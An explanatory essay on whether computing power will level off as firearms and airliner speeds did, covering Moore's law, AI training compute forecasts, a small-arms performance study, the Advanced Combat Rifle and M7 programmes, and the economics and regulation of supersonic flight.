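# Whether computing will level off as firearms and aircraft did

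## The question and the terms it needs

A technological plateau is a long period in which a stated measure of a technology hardly improves. The speed of airliners is the best-known case. Ocean liners carried passengers between continents at about 35 kilometres per hour in 1900, and the Boeing 707 did so at 885 kilometres per hour in 1958. Airliner speeds have stayed almost constant since, as the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil noted in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*. Firearms also improved quickly and then nearly stopped improving on the measures people had cared about.

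Computing's rapid growth has lasted longer. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up computer chips. Half a century later, Apple's M1 Max had more than 50 billion. *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law* (Smil, 2022) compares that rise with a less than tenfold gain in top travel speed over the twentieth century. Whether and when computing will level off too matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because many of their forecasts assume that computing power will keep growing. If growth stopped soon, machines that match people at most intellectual work could arrive much later than those forecasts suggest, or might never arrive through increases in computing power.

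### The argument in three steps

The case for expecting a plateau is short:

1. Technologies that improve fast level off.
2. Computing has improved fast.
3. So computing will level off, perhaps before machines match people.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2007), in *Shaping the future*, compared computing with transport in a talk to engineers in Munich. He said that top travel speed had risen fastest between 1920 and 1950 and had flattened after 1970. He thought computing in 2007 resembled transport in the 1930s, and he expected the growth in components per chip to stop near the scale of atoms. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski (2014), in *Web Design*, told a conference of designers that the internet was now leveling off as aviation had, partly because people's machines were already good enough for them. Smil ended *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* (2023), an essay for The Wall Street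 Journal, by predicting that for computers, as for every technology before them, "the period of rapid exponential growth will soon become history".

None of these three was writing mainly about AI, but in *The Perils of Extrapolation* the writer Peter Frase (2011) applied Stross's reasoning to two commentators who were. Both had just projected the growth of processing power into the indefinite future, and one of them, Kevin Drum, predicted that AI would go from a tenth of a human brain to a whole one so fast that it would seem to come from nowhere. Frase replied that people in the 1950s had extrapolated travel speed in the same way and predicted flying cars and voyages to other planets.

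The history of other technologies supports the claim that computing will level off at some time, but it gives much less support to the claim that this will happen "perhaps before machines match people". To support that second claim, a forecaster needs to know roughly when growth will stop and how much computation it takes to match people, and aircraft speeds don't help estimate that amount. Smil based his "soon" on signs of slowing in the chips themselves, not on other technologies. People cite firearms and aircraft because they stalled, so these two cases cannot show how common stalling is.

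### What an exception would be

People who call computing an exception may mean different things, and some of these claims are much easier to defend than others.

The boldest claim is that computing, or something built on it, will never level off. Stross traced this idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who asked whether such technologies might exist and suggested AI as a candidate. A machine as capable as a person could run faster on more hardware, and it might then design a machine more capable than itself. To show how strange the idea is, Stross extended the trend in transport past the Moon landings, which would have meant reaching Jupiter in 1982, Alpha Centauri by 1990 and faster-than-light travel by 2000. Vinge's route starts with a machine that can use more and more hardware, so a plateau in hardware could block it if the plateau came first.

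Growth cannot continue forever. Cegłowski illustrated this with a sheet of paper which, folded in half fifty times, would make a stack reaching nearly to the Sun. Even writers who resist the comparison with aircraft accept this. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) agrees that all such growth ends, but denies that this is a reason to expect it to end now.

So a more defensible meaning is that computing levels off like everything else, but later or at a higher level. Its growth has already been unusually large. Smil's figures for intercontinental travel show between four and five doublings from 1900 to 1958, while his figures for transistors show about 24 in fifty years. Computing had passed travel's total multiple by the end of the 1970s, but that does not show how many doublings are left.

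In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) offers a physical reason for the difference. Aircraft engineers had to make things bigger and faster, which took more energy as size increased, whereas chip engineers saved energy by making things smaller. Kelly repeats a joke by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that if air travel had improved like chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox.

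Kelly also had in mind another kind of exception, in which each technology levels off but a successor keeps the broader measure rising. His evidence was the inventor Ray Kurzweil's reconstruction of calculations per second per $1,000 since 1900, which covers electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, transistor density can stall while computation per dollar keeps rising. But Alexander describes the airspeed record the same way, with several generations of engines raising it in turn until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. A run of successful replacements is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that another will come.

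Computing could also follow the ordinary pattern and level off only after machines had passed people. Since nothing improves forever, a forecaster has to find out when improvement will stop, at what level, and whether that level is above or below the one that matters for machine intelligence.

### Growth, doubling time and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Exponential growth can be slow. A crop yield that rises 2 percent a year is growing exponentially, but it takes 35 years to double. The doubling time is the handiest way to describe such growth. If a quantity doubles every T months, it doubles 12/T times a year, so it multiplies by 2^(12/T) each year.

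The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows about 2.5-fold in a year (2^(12/9)) and roughly 10,000-fold in a decade. If it doubled every two years instead, it would grow about 1.4-fold in a year (2^(12/24)) and 32-fold in a decade.

An S-curve starts like exponential growth, then slows, and finally flattens at a level that forecasters call the ceiling. Many of the writers quoted here call the curve a "sigmoid". Alexander's example is an epidemic. At first each patient infects others and the number of cases multiplies. Later, most of the people a patient meets have already had the disease, so new cases come more slowly, and when nobody is left to infect, the total stops rising. Frase warned that someone on the early part of such a curve may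 be unable to tell it from an exponential.

The date of a plateau and its level have to be considered together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that an ability requires 1,000 times as much computation as machines have today, and that computation doubles every nine months. Machines would reach that level in about seven and a half years. If growth stopped after five years, computation would have risen only about 100-fold, and hardware growth would never make the ability possible. If the ability required only 50 times today's computation, machines would reach that level before the plateau. If growth instead slowed after the fifth year to a doubling every three years, machines would still reach the 1,000-fold level, but it would take about fifteen years in total.

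### Chips, computation and training

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring between them. An AI chip is designed to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work of running or training an AI model. The Rubin, a recent AI chip from NVIDIA, has 336 billion transistors. They sit on two pieces of silicon joined in a single package, so the number of transistors per chip now depends on whether one chip means the whole package or each piece.

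Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Moore gave the period as one year, and in 1975 he changed it to two. The law has fit well: starting from the 4004's 2,300 transistors, 25 doublings in fifty years would give about 77 billion, and Apple has reached more than 50 billion. It is not a law of nature. Kelly quotes Moore and the engineer Carver Mead, who named the law, as attributing the regularity to economics and belief: chip companies planned for the pace because they expected their rivals to keep it.

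Moore's law concerns the number of transistors, not the speed of a computer. Cegłowski recounts that around 2005 heat stopped Intel from raising its processors' clock speeds further, yet the transistor count kept climbing. This is one reason to be wary of the many announcements that the law has ended. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that it would last ten more years and, by Kelly's account, predicted another ten in 1988. More recently, the article *Moore's law* (2026) also describes the law as having reached its end.

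The usual unit of computation in AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, so the two are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's specifications list a single Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and more than ten times as many on less precise four-bit numbers, so a speed is hard to interpret without the precision.

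Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses for it. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a large language model, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One Rubin chip working at its full 16-bit speed would need about 4,000 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand of them would need two weeks, or longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

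Developers can also get more out of each FLOP. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that the same AI performance takes less computation. For a given result, a method that needs a third of the FLOP is equivalent to having three times the hardware. Forecasters therefore often multiply training compute by the gain from better methods and call the product effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold in a year and methods became, say, three times as efficient, effective compute would grow fifteenfold.

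### Why AI forecasts lean on computing power

Forecasters rely on computing power because AI performance has risen with it and because they can measure it. Training with more computation, power and data has consistently produced better models, and Epoch AI describes scale as the dominant factor in recent AI progress. It estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Better algorithms and data also matter, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it is hard to predict when someone will find a better method. Forecasters can see part of the coming supply of compute early because chips and data centres take money and time to build, around two years for a data centre that draws a gigawatt. Some forecasts treat the relationship between compute and performance as strictly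 proportional. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The paper applies the past ratio between growth in time horizon and growth in compute to future compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

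Developers have increased training compute by buying better chips, using more chips together, and training for longer. If chips stopped improving, training compute could still grow for a while through the other two methods, but each increase would cost more than the last.

### The order of the steps

A forecaster has to choose a measure first, because an industry can level off on one measure while it keeps improving on another. In a 1975 speech, Moore extrapolated the growth in the diameter of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to show how silly such exercises could be. He projected a wafer nearly two metres across by the year 2000. Wafers reached only 30 centimetres, but the number of components per chip kept doubling.

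Once the forecaster has chosen a measure, they can ask why earlier technologies stalled on theirs, since a physical limit, a rising cost and a lack of customers leave different warning signs. A wider set of past technologies then supplies a base rate, meaning how often fast improvement lasted for a given time. Fitting an S-curve to the data on computing gives an estimate of the ceiling, but the forecaster needs to know how far to trust it. They also need evidence on how close chips are to physical limits, whether the money, research effort and demand behind them will last, and how much of the recent growth came from better chips rather than from more of them. From all this, the forecaster can estimate a range of dates and levels for a plateau. They can compare that range with estimates of the computation that machine intelligence requires, then run the AI forecast with and without the slowdown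 to see how far the dates move.

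## Choosing what to measure, with firearms as the test case

Whether firearms have stalled depends on what we measure. One obvious measure is muzzle energy, the energy a projectile carries as it leaves the barrel, which equals half its mass times the square of its speed. The Brown Bess, the British army's musket in the eighteenth century, fired a 32-gram ball at 457 metres per second, which gives about 3,350 joules. The M27, an American assault rifle of 2008, fires a 4-gram bullet at 900 metres per second, which gives about 1,660 joules. Muzzle energy halved in nearly three centuries, while the maximum rate of fire rose from 3 shots a minute to 700.

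### A measure that keeps rising

Both weapons come from the data set in *Discovering a Regularity*, in which Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory looked for something like Moore's law in small arms. The data set covers more than 120 infantry weapons, mostly Western European and American, from medieval bows to assault rifles. For each weapon, they recorded the projectile's mass, its muzzle velocity, the maximum rate of fire, and the maximum effective range, which is the greatest distance at which a soldier has an acceptable chance of hitting and disabling an enemy.

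Muzzle energy showed no regular trend over the centuries, so they combined the attributes into a single score:

f = k∏x_i^α_i

Each x is one of the attributes, and its exponent α determines how much it counts. With an exponent of 2, doubling the attribute quadruples the score, and with an exponent near 0 the attribute hardly matters. The constant k only sets the scale. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, and ordinary regression can then find the weights. Alexander and Nelson had done this for jet engines in 1973 and found that a weighted sum of an engine's attributes tracked the year it appeared.

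Kott and his co-authors tried five growth curves. For each one, they searched for the combination of exponents and curve shape that put the weapons' scores closest to the curve.

- Curve A is plain exponential growth.
- In curve B, the logarithm of the score rises with the square of time.
- In curve C, it rises with the cube of time.
- In curve D, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
- Curve E is exponential at one rate until 1832 and at another rate afterwards. A historian had argued that technical change sped up around then.

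They rejected curve A because it gave rate of fire an exponent of only 0.02, which seemed implausible when gunmakers had worked so hard to increase the rate. Of the other four, they preferred B because it was simpler and better at predicting later weapons. When they fitted the curves only to weapons known in 1800 or 1900 and predicted the later ones, B had the smallest average error, 11 percent against 15 percent for E. E fitted the data slightly better, even on a statistic that penalises extra parameters. In the journal version, *Anticipating the Next Technology*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) wrote that the five curves differ "relatively little" in how well they fit.

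With curve B, the score is 1.1 × 10^-6 × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39, where V is velocity in metres per second, D range in metres, M mass in kilograms and R shots per minute. The curve itself is log f = 1 + 8.27 × 10^-6 × (year − 1200)^2, with logarithms to base 10. This is faster than exponential growth: the doubling time shrinks from about 180 years in 1300 to about 23 years in 2000. Applying the formula to six weapons from the 2019 paper gives these scores:

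| Weapon | Year | Muzzle energy (joules) | Shots per minute | Effective range (metres) | Log of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 113 | 5 | 75 | 1.5 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 801 | 1 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 3,119 | 1 | 75 | 2.8 |
| Brown Bess | 1722 | 3,352 | 3 | 75 | 3.0 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 1,891 | 7 | 270 | 4.3 |
| M27 | 2008 | 1,661 | 700 | 550 | 6.0 |

Each unit in the last column is a factor of ten, so the M27 scores 1,000 times as high as the Brown Bess. Most of the increase comes from range, which multiplies the score by about 108. The higher rate of fire multiplies it by about 8 and the higher velocity by about 4, while the lighter bullet cuts it by more than two thirds.

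### What the composite can't show

Because the regression fitted the weights to produce a trend, finding one is weak evidence that rifles have become more useful at that pace. It is still some evidence, since four exponents could not have lined up 120 weapons this closely unless their attributes had mostly changed in a consistent direction. But the weights depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. The exponent for rate of fire runs from 0.02 with curve A to 0.92 with curve C, so changing the curve changes the definition of a good rifle. Kott and colleagues leave open whether their score measures performance at all, and they warn that a designer can't get a better weapon merely by raising it.

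A more serious problem with using the result as evidence against a plateau is that the study could not have found one. All five candidate curves rise forever, and none is an S-curve, which levels off. Even the claim that growth is still accelerating depends on preferring curve B to curve E, under which small arms have improved at a constant rate since 1832.

The scores of recent weapons are some evidence of a slowdown. The highest score in the data is 6.18, a level curve B passed in about 1991. By 2018 the curve had reached 6.53, more than twice the best weapon's score. The gap might be chance, but every weapon in the data from after 1991 is below the curve.

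Two of the attributes, rate of fire and range, also overstate the advantage of modern rifles. A rifle firing 700 shots a minute empties a thirty-round magazine in under three seconds, whereas a musketeer could keep up three shots a minute for much longer. The range figures are even less reliable. Weaver (1990), in *System Error Budgets, Target Distributions and Hitting Performance Estimates for General-Purpose Rifles*, a US Army analysis, concluded that all general-purpose rifles have the same effective range when judged by single-shot hits. Weaver wanted the Army to review instructions that assumed 550 metres for its M16A2 rifle, the same figure that the data set gives for the M27. Entering 300 metres instead, the longest distance on the Army's qualification course at the time, reduces the M27's score to about a quarter of its original value.

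### The case that rifles stalled

The researchers who compiled the data set note that the muzzle velocity of rifles has stayed between about 800 and 1,000 metres per second for a century, and they found little sign that anyone wants a higher rate of fire.

Old designs have also lasted. The M2 heavy machine gun, which the US Army adopted in 1933, is still in service, as is the M240 machine gun, which is based on a Belgian design of the 1950s. The Army's M4 carbine is a short version of the M16, which soldiers first carried in the 1960s. The Western Journal's *The U.S. Army Is the Most Powerful in the World* describes the programme to replace the M4 as the first major change of its kind in about 65 years.

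The US Army tried to develop a much better rifle, which is evidence that long service doesn't just reflect a lack of effort. In 1985 it approved the Advanced Combat Rifle programme, which sought a rifle at least twice as likely as the M16A2 to hit an enemy under realistic battlefield conditions. The programme cost about $300 million, according to Sandboxx's *The ACR program or how the Army spent 300 million dollars*.

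*Advanced Combat Rifle (ACR) Program, Volume I, ACR Program Summary* (Shisler and Mango, 1992), the official account, starts from the premise that the rifle was already much more accurate than the person holding it. In a fixed mount, an M16A2 scattered its shots by about 0.275 mils (one mil is roughly a metre at a kilometre). The planners assumed that soldiers under stress would misaim by about 3 mils at 300 to 400 metres. At 300 metres, the rifle and its ammunition would contribute 8 centimetres of error and the soldier 90. A more precise barrel would hardly have helped, so the designers made rifles that fired several projectiles per trigger pull, spread out to make up for bad aim. The planners calculated that three projectiles would roughly double the chance of at least one hit.

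Four companies built rifles for the test. The AAI and Steyr rifles fired flechettes, which are small darts. Colt's fired cartridges that held two bullets each, and Heckler & Koch's fired bursts of ammunition that had no metal case. In 1990, soldiers and airmen at Fort Benning in Georgia tested each rifle against the M16A2. They shot at briefly exposed targets 25 to 600 metres away, some of them moving. To add stress, they exercised before shooting and competed with one another.

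None of the new rifles hit more targets on the first trigger pull than the M16A2 did. The flechette rifles did worse at middle and long range because the darts scattered more than twice as widely as bullets. Shisler and Mango explain that the soldiers aimed better than the planners had assumed, so the bursts spread too widely to help. They doubted that anyone could build a rifle with a burst tight enough to improve on the soldiers' actual aim.

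Even here, whether the programme failed depends partly on the measure. When soldiers fired two-bullet cartridges automatically at short range, their estimated chance of disabling an enemy with the first trigger pull was higher than with the standard rifle. The caseless ammunition worked well and would have lightened the soldier's load. But the programme missed the target the Army had set five years before the test.

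The limits are mostly human. A soldier's aim limits how much a more precise rifle can achieve. Recoil pushes later shots in a burst off target, and it grows with the mass and speed of the bullet. A soldier can carry only so much weight, so heavier ammunition also means fewer rounds. Engineers can still build a more powerful gun, but its recoil and weight make it a worse weapon for someone on foot.

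### A new rifle with a computer on top

The US Army has since tested these limits again with its M7 rifle, which fires a larger 6.8-millimetre round and first reached units in 2024. *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the new round did more damage to the tested targets than the old one. But the M7 weighs more than 3.6 kilograms unloaded and nearly 4.5 with its sound suppressor, compared with 2.9 for the M4A1, according to Military Times' *It's official* (2026). Its magazine holds 20 rounds, compared with 30 for the M4. After complaints from soldiers, the Army planned to begin issuing a shorter and lighter version, the M8, in December 2026. It had taken delivery of about 50,000 M7s and requested no more for the 2027 fiscal year.

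The less conventional part is the M157 sight, which contains a laser range finder, weather sensors and a small computer. According to Centrum.cz's *Američané nahrazují legendární M4*, the soldier points at a target and presses a button, and the display shows an aiming point corrected for distance, slope, temperature and wind.

Analysts now expect much of the improvement in rifles to come from devices like this one. To stay on curve B until 2050, the best weapon's log score would have to rise by 0.80. Kott and colleagues found 0.78 of this in projects already under way, with 0.08 from higher velocity, 0.16 from a heavier bullet and 0.54 from computerised aiming. More than two thirds of the expected gain therefore depends on electronics, and on the assumption that they will extend effective range by 70 percent. Older guns are getting electronics too. Terrill (2026), in *FN America unveils M240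 upgrade kit for modern optics*, reports on a kit that adapts the M240 machine gun to night-vision and thermal scopes.

Field results are mixed so far. In a 2023 trial, soldiers rated the sight's usability "below average/failing", and a rifle with the sight attached had a low chance of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. DOT&E later found that soldiers could engage targets at extended distances, but most of the M250 machine guns fitted with the sight lost their alignment, and complaints about its handling persisted.

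The gain at ordinary distances may also be modest. Weaver had concluded that errors from wind and misjudged range make no practical difference to hitting with general-purpose rifles, because aiming errors are bigger and most targets are close. The M157 corrects for wind and range but doesn't steady the shooter's hands. It should help more in long-range fighting, and soldiers returning from Afghanistan reported that about half of their engagements took place beyond 300 metres.

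So rifles as mechanical devices look close to a plateau, while the performance of a soldier with a rifle and a computing sight may still be improving. The first trend matters more for forecasting barrel sales, and the second for forecasting casualties.

### Choosing a measure for computing

It is safest to choose the measure before looking at the trend, and to choose the one the forecast depends on. Otherwise forecasters can pick measures that confirm what they expect, which is easy to do in computing. Those who expect growth can switch to a new measure whenever an old one flattens, and those who expect a plateau can pick one that has already flattened.

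Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. It largely stopped rising around 2005, so anyone who wants to show that computers have stalled can conveniently point to it. It matters little for the total amount of AI computation, because manufacturers can add more units that work side by side instead of running each one faster. It matters more when steps must happen in order, as when a language model produces its answer word by word.

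Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. It differs slightly from the number per chip, which a manufacturer can also raise by joining pieces of silicon, as in the Rubin. Smaller transistors have been one of the main ways to make computation cheaper and more energy-efficient, so density is a useful warning sign for forecasters, even though no AI model needs it for its own sake.

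Price-performance, the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys, is much closer to what AI developers care about. It determines how much computing power they can get for a fixed budget, and it affects whether an AI system that can do a job is cheaper than a person. A fair comparison between chips has to use the same numerical precision. Prices include the seller's profit, so price-performance can change while the chip stays the same.

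Computation per joule is the measure that matters when electricity is scarcer than money. A watt is one joule per second, so a data centre's maximum speed is its power supply multiplied by its computation per joule. If a data centre supplies its chips with one gigawatt, or 10^9 joules per second, and the chips perform 10^12 operations per joule, they can perform 10^21 operations per second. At that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take just under six days. If the power supply can't grow, only more efficient chips can shorten that time.

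Total capacity is the combined speed of all the chips in use. It is the most direct of the five measures for forecasts that tie AI progress to training compute, because it limits how large a training run can be. It is also the easiest to misread as technical progress, since Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, for example, reflects both better chips and more of them.

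## Finding why improvement stopped, with aircraft as the test case

Airliners got faster for about four decades and then stopped. Cegłowski's *Web Design* gives speeds of 170 kilometres per hour for the Junkers G-24 in the 1920s, 333 for the DC-3 in the 1930s and 480 for the Boeing Stratocruiser in the 1940s. The Boeing 707 flew nearly twice as fast as the Stratocruiser in 1958. Smil, writing in IEEE Spectrum, puts the Boeing 787's cruising speed only a few percent above the 707's, while Cegłowski puts it slightly below.

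Military and experimental aircraft kept getting faster for longer. The F-104 fighter of 1956 reached 2,125 kilometres per hour and the F-15 of 1975 reached 3,019. Two records from this period still stand. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in flight, reached about 7,270 in 1967, and the SR-71 spy plane set the record for jets in 1976, at about 3,530.

Engineers therefore knew how to fly much faster than the 707 when airliner speeds levelled off. Airlines kept to lower speeds mostly because flying faster was expensive and passengers would pay little extra for it, and partly because of the law.

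### What speed costs

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres per hour at cruising altitude. Well below Mach 1, pressure waves travel ahead of the aircraft, and the air starts to move aside before it arrives. At around Mach 0.85, the air over the top of the wing exceeds the speed of sound in places, where shock waves form and drag rises steeply. Swept wings delay this rise in drag a little, and airliners cruise just below the speed at which it begins. A supersonic aircraft makes shock waves along its whole length, and its engines must supply the energy in those waves for as long as it flies supersonically.

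The range equation for jets shows what this does to fuel use:

R = (V/c) × (L/D) × ln(W₁/W₂)

R is the distance flown and V is the speed. L/D is lift divided by drag, and c is the weight of fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust. W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, so their difference is the fuel burned. The table applies the equation to a 6,000-kilometre crossing, slightly longer than London to New York, using round figures for an early Boeing 747 and for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. It leaves out the climb and the reserve fuel.

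| | Early 747 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 900 | 2,150 |
| Lift divided by drag | 17 | 7.3 |
| Fuel burned per hour per unit of thrust | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Fuel burned, as share of starting weight | 21% | 37% |
| Starting weight (tonnes) | 330 | 185 |
| Seats | 370 | 100 |
| Fuel per seat (kg) | 190 | 680 |

Concorde burns about 3.6 times as much fuel per seat as the 747 because of its drag and weight. Drag cuts its L/D to less than half the 747's. It also weighs about 1.9 tonnes per seat at the start of the cruise, compared with 0.9 for the 747, partly because it has to lift so much fuel. The engines don't add to the difference. They burn twice as much fuel per hour for the same thrust, but the aircraft covers more than twice the distance in that hour, so V/c is higher for Concorde. IEEE Spectrum's *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's Law* also attributes the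 stall in airliner speeds to the energy that faster flight takes.

Heat sets another limit. Air that an aircraft brings to rest at its nose warms to T × (1 + 0.2M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At cruising altitude, where the air is at about −57 °C, the nose reaches about 120 °C at Mach 2 and more than 330 °C at Mach 3. Ordinary aluminium alloys can just withstand 120 °C over a long service life, but not 330 °C, so the builders of the SR-71 used titanium, which is expensive and hard to work.

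As a result, flying slightly faster than a 707 wasn't worth the cost. Supersonic airliners were still possible, but an airline that wanted a real gain in speed had to accept a very different and much more expensive aircraft.

### Booms, ozone and the law

In the 1960s most of the industry expected airlines to accept it. Boeing put its best engineers on the 2707, a supersonic airliner designed for about 2,900 kilometres per hour, and saw the 747 as a stopgap that would end up carrying freight.

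The 2707's opponents concentrated on the sonic boom. The shock waves from different parts of a supersonic aircraft merge on their way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people below hear as a loud crack. This happens along the whole supersonic part of a flight, so a single crossing of the United States could disturb a strip of land thousands of kilometres long. The US Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months and found that the noise bothered people. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* recounts how he wrote to congressmen, mayors and newspaper editors at night after his day job. Others worried about the ozone layer, because supersonic airliners fly high enough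 to release nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where these gases can destroy ozone.

Congress cut off the 2707's funding in 1971, two years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. People often blame the ban for the end of American supersonic airliners, but it could have contributed only if people already expected it.

The ban applied to supersonic flight over land, however little noise reached the ground. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the agency had no good way to monitor booms, so it chose a rule it could enforce. That rule removed much of the reason to develop a quieter supersonic aircraft, since even a silent one would have needed special permission to fly that fast over land.

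### What three hours were worth

Concorde did enter service and cut the trip between New York and London from about seven hours to just under three and a half. According to Blick's *Concorde-Erbe* (2026), bans on supersonic flight over the United States and much of Europe left it with little more than the routes from London and Paris to New York. Production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft. Airlines retired the fleet in 2003, mainly for economic reasons, three years after a fatal crash in Paris.

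Small production runs make development very expensive per aircraft. If an airliner cost $15 billion to develop, the manufacturer would have to recover about $940 million per aircraft on a run of 16, compared with $30 million on a run of 500.

Demand was small partly because each doubling of speed saves only half as many hours as the doubling before it. A liner travelling at 35 kilometres per hour took about a week to cover 6,000 kilometres. The 707, at 885 kilometres per hour, took less than seven hours. Concorde was more than twice as fast as the 707, but it could save only about four of those hours. Time spent getting to and from airports made that saving an even smaller share of the whole journey.

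If a supersonic ticket cost $3,000 more and saved three and a half hours, it would make sense only for someone who values an hour at more than about $860. There were enough such people to fill a small fleet on one very lucrative route, and the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* describes Concorde as drawing its passengers from first and business class. Cegłowski thinks that for everyone else, being able to get anywhere in the world within a day was good enough.

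### Longer gaps and smaller gains

Air forces don't sell tickets, and they value speed more than passengers do, yet their aircraft stopped getting faster too. Alach (2008), in *Slowing Military Change*, a monograph for the US Army War College, measured how long weapons took to develop and how much each generation improved on the last. Alach, an analyst with the New Zealand Army, covered American fighters, Soviet tanks and mostly American cruisers. The fighters show the pattern best:

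| Fighter | Entered service | Years from concept to service | Top speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-26 | 1933 | 2 | 377 |
| P-40 | 1940 | 3 | 609 |
| F-104 | 1956 | 4 | 2,125 |
| F-4 | 1961 | 8 | 2,415 |
| F-15 | 1975 | 10 | 3,019 |
| F/A-18 | 1982 | 10 | 2,190 |

The next American fighter, the F-22, took 24 years from its first requirements to operational service in 2005. It was stealthy and could cruise at supersonic speed, but its top speed was no higher than the F-15's.

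The time tanks took to go from prototype to service hardly changed, but the gaps between prototypes grew from five years (T-62 to T-64) to nine (T-72 to T-80) and then twelve (T-80 to T-90). Range on internal fuel rose only from 450 kilometres for the T-54 to about 600 for the T-90. The last big advance Alach found in cruisers was Aegis, a system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, which arrived in 1983.

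Alach considers three causes. One is the end of the Cold War, and with it the rivalry that had made each side hurry. This can't be the whole explanation, because the slowdown began in the mid-1970s and President Reagan's large increase in military research spending in the early 1980s didn't reverse it. Another cause is bureaucracy, as procurement came to involve more offices and more scrutiny. Officials also became less willing to accept risks like those of the F-104, which killed so many pilots that it became known as the Widow Maker.

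The remaining cause is technical. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections between pairs of parts, so four parts have six connections and six parts have fifteen, and each connection can fail. Some fields had also neared the limits of existing materials and designs. Alach cites a rule of thumb that 20 percent of the price buys 80 percent of the best available performance. Rising prices led governments to order fewer aircraft, which raised the price of each one further.

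The general trend is convincing, though the speed column overstates it. The F-16 and, indirectly, the F/A-18 came out of an Air Force program for a cheaper alternative to the F-15, so their lower speeds partly reflect a choice to save money. Alach's performance table also leaves out stealth, the main goal of the F-22's designers.

Aircraft electronics, however, kept improving. The F-22 had roughly 5,000 times the computer memory of the F-15. Alach asks whether speed, range and firepower had therefore become the wrong measures, and answers that armed forces were still organised around fighters, tanks and warships, while drones had only a niche role. That answer is now dated, since drones have become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine.

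### What improved after speed stopped

Many of the most important gains in civil aviation came after 1970. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that the average fuel burn of new airliners fell by about 45 percent between 1968 and 2014. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that the risk of death fell by about 97 percent, from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The average US domestic fare fell by about a third after inflation between 1995 and 2023, according to government figures that exclude baggage fees. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, and traffic recovered to pass its 2019 level in 2024.

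These gains were central to a 2009 disagreement about computing. In an online discussion of what would follow the end of Moore's law, Stross predicted that chips would become cheap commodities and that the computer industry would suffer a huge recession, as aerospace had when it hit a "performance wall" around 1970. He expected interesting work to move to networking and software.

The blogger Alex Harrowell replied that civil aviation became economically and socially interesting only after that wall. The important developments were the 747 and 737 families, automatic landing and the founding of Airbus, which led to cheap weekend flights around Europe and to Kenyan farmers sending produce there in the spare space on returning aircraft. Harrowell wrote that people who had watched films about air hostesses before the wall flew themselves after it. *Speed is not the only measure of progress*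 (2009), a blog post on the exchange, blamed science fiction for teaching its readers to measure progress only by power and speed.

Harrowell is right about aviation's effects on the world, but this doesn't refute Stross's claim about performance, since aircraft speeds leveled off around 1970 while passenger numbers kept growing.

The comparison may even understate what cheap hardware could do after a plateau in computing. Ten chips can often do a large calculation nearly ten times as fast as one if the work divides well, whereas ten 747s can't get a passenger to New York any faster than one.

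### The supersonic revival as a test

If law was the main obstacle to faster airliners, repealing it should bring them back. In June 2025, a US executive order told the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight by 3 December. *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency missed the date and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposed rule would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with around 2 for Concorde. Aerospace America (2026) pointed out that the rule would limit pressure but set no standard for loudness or annoyance.

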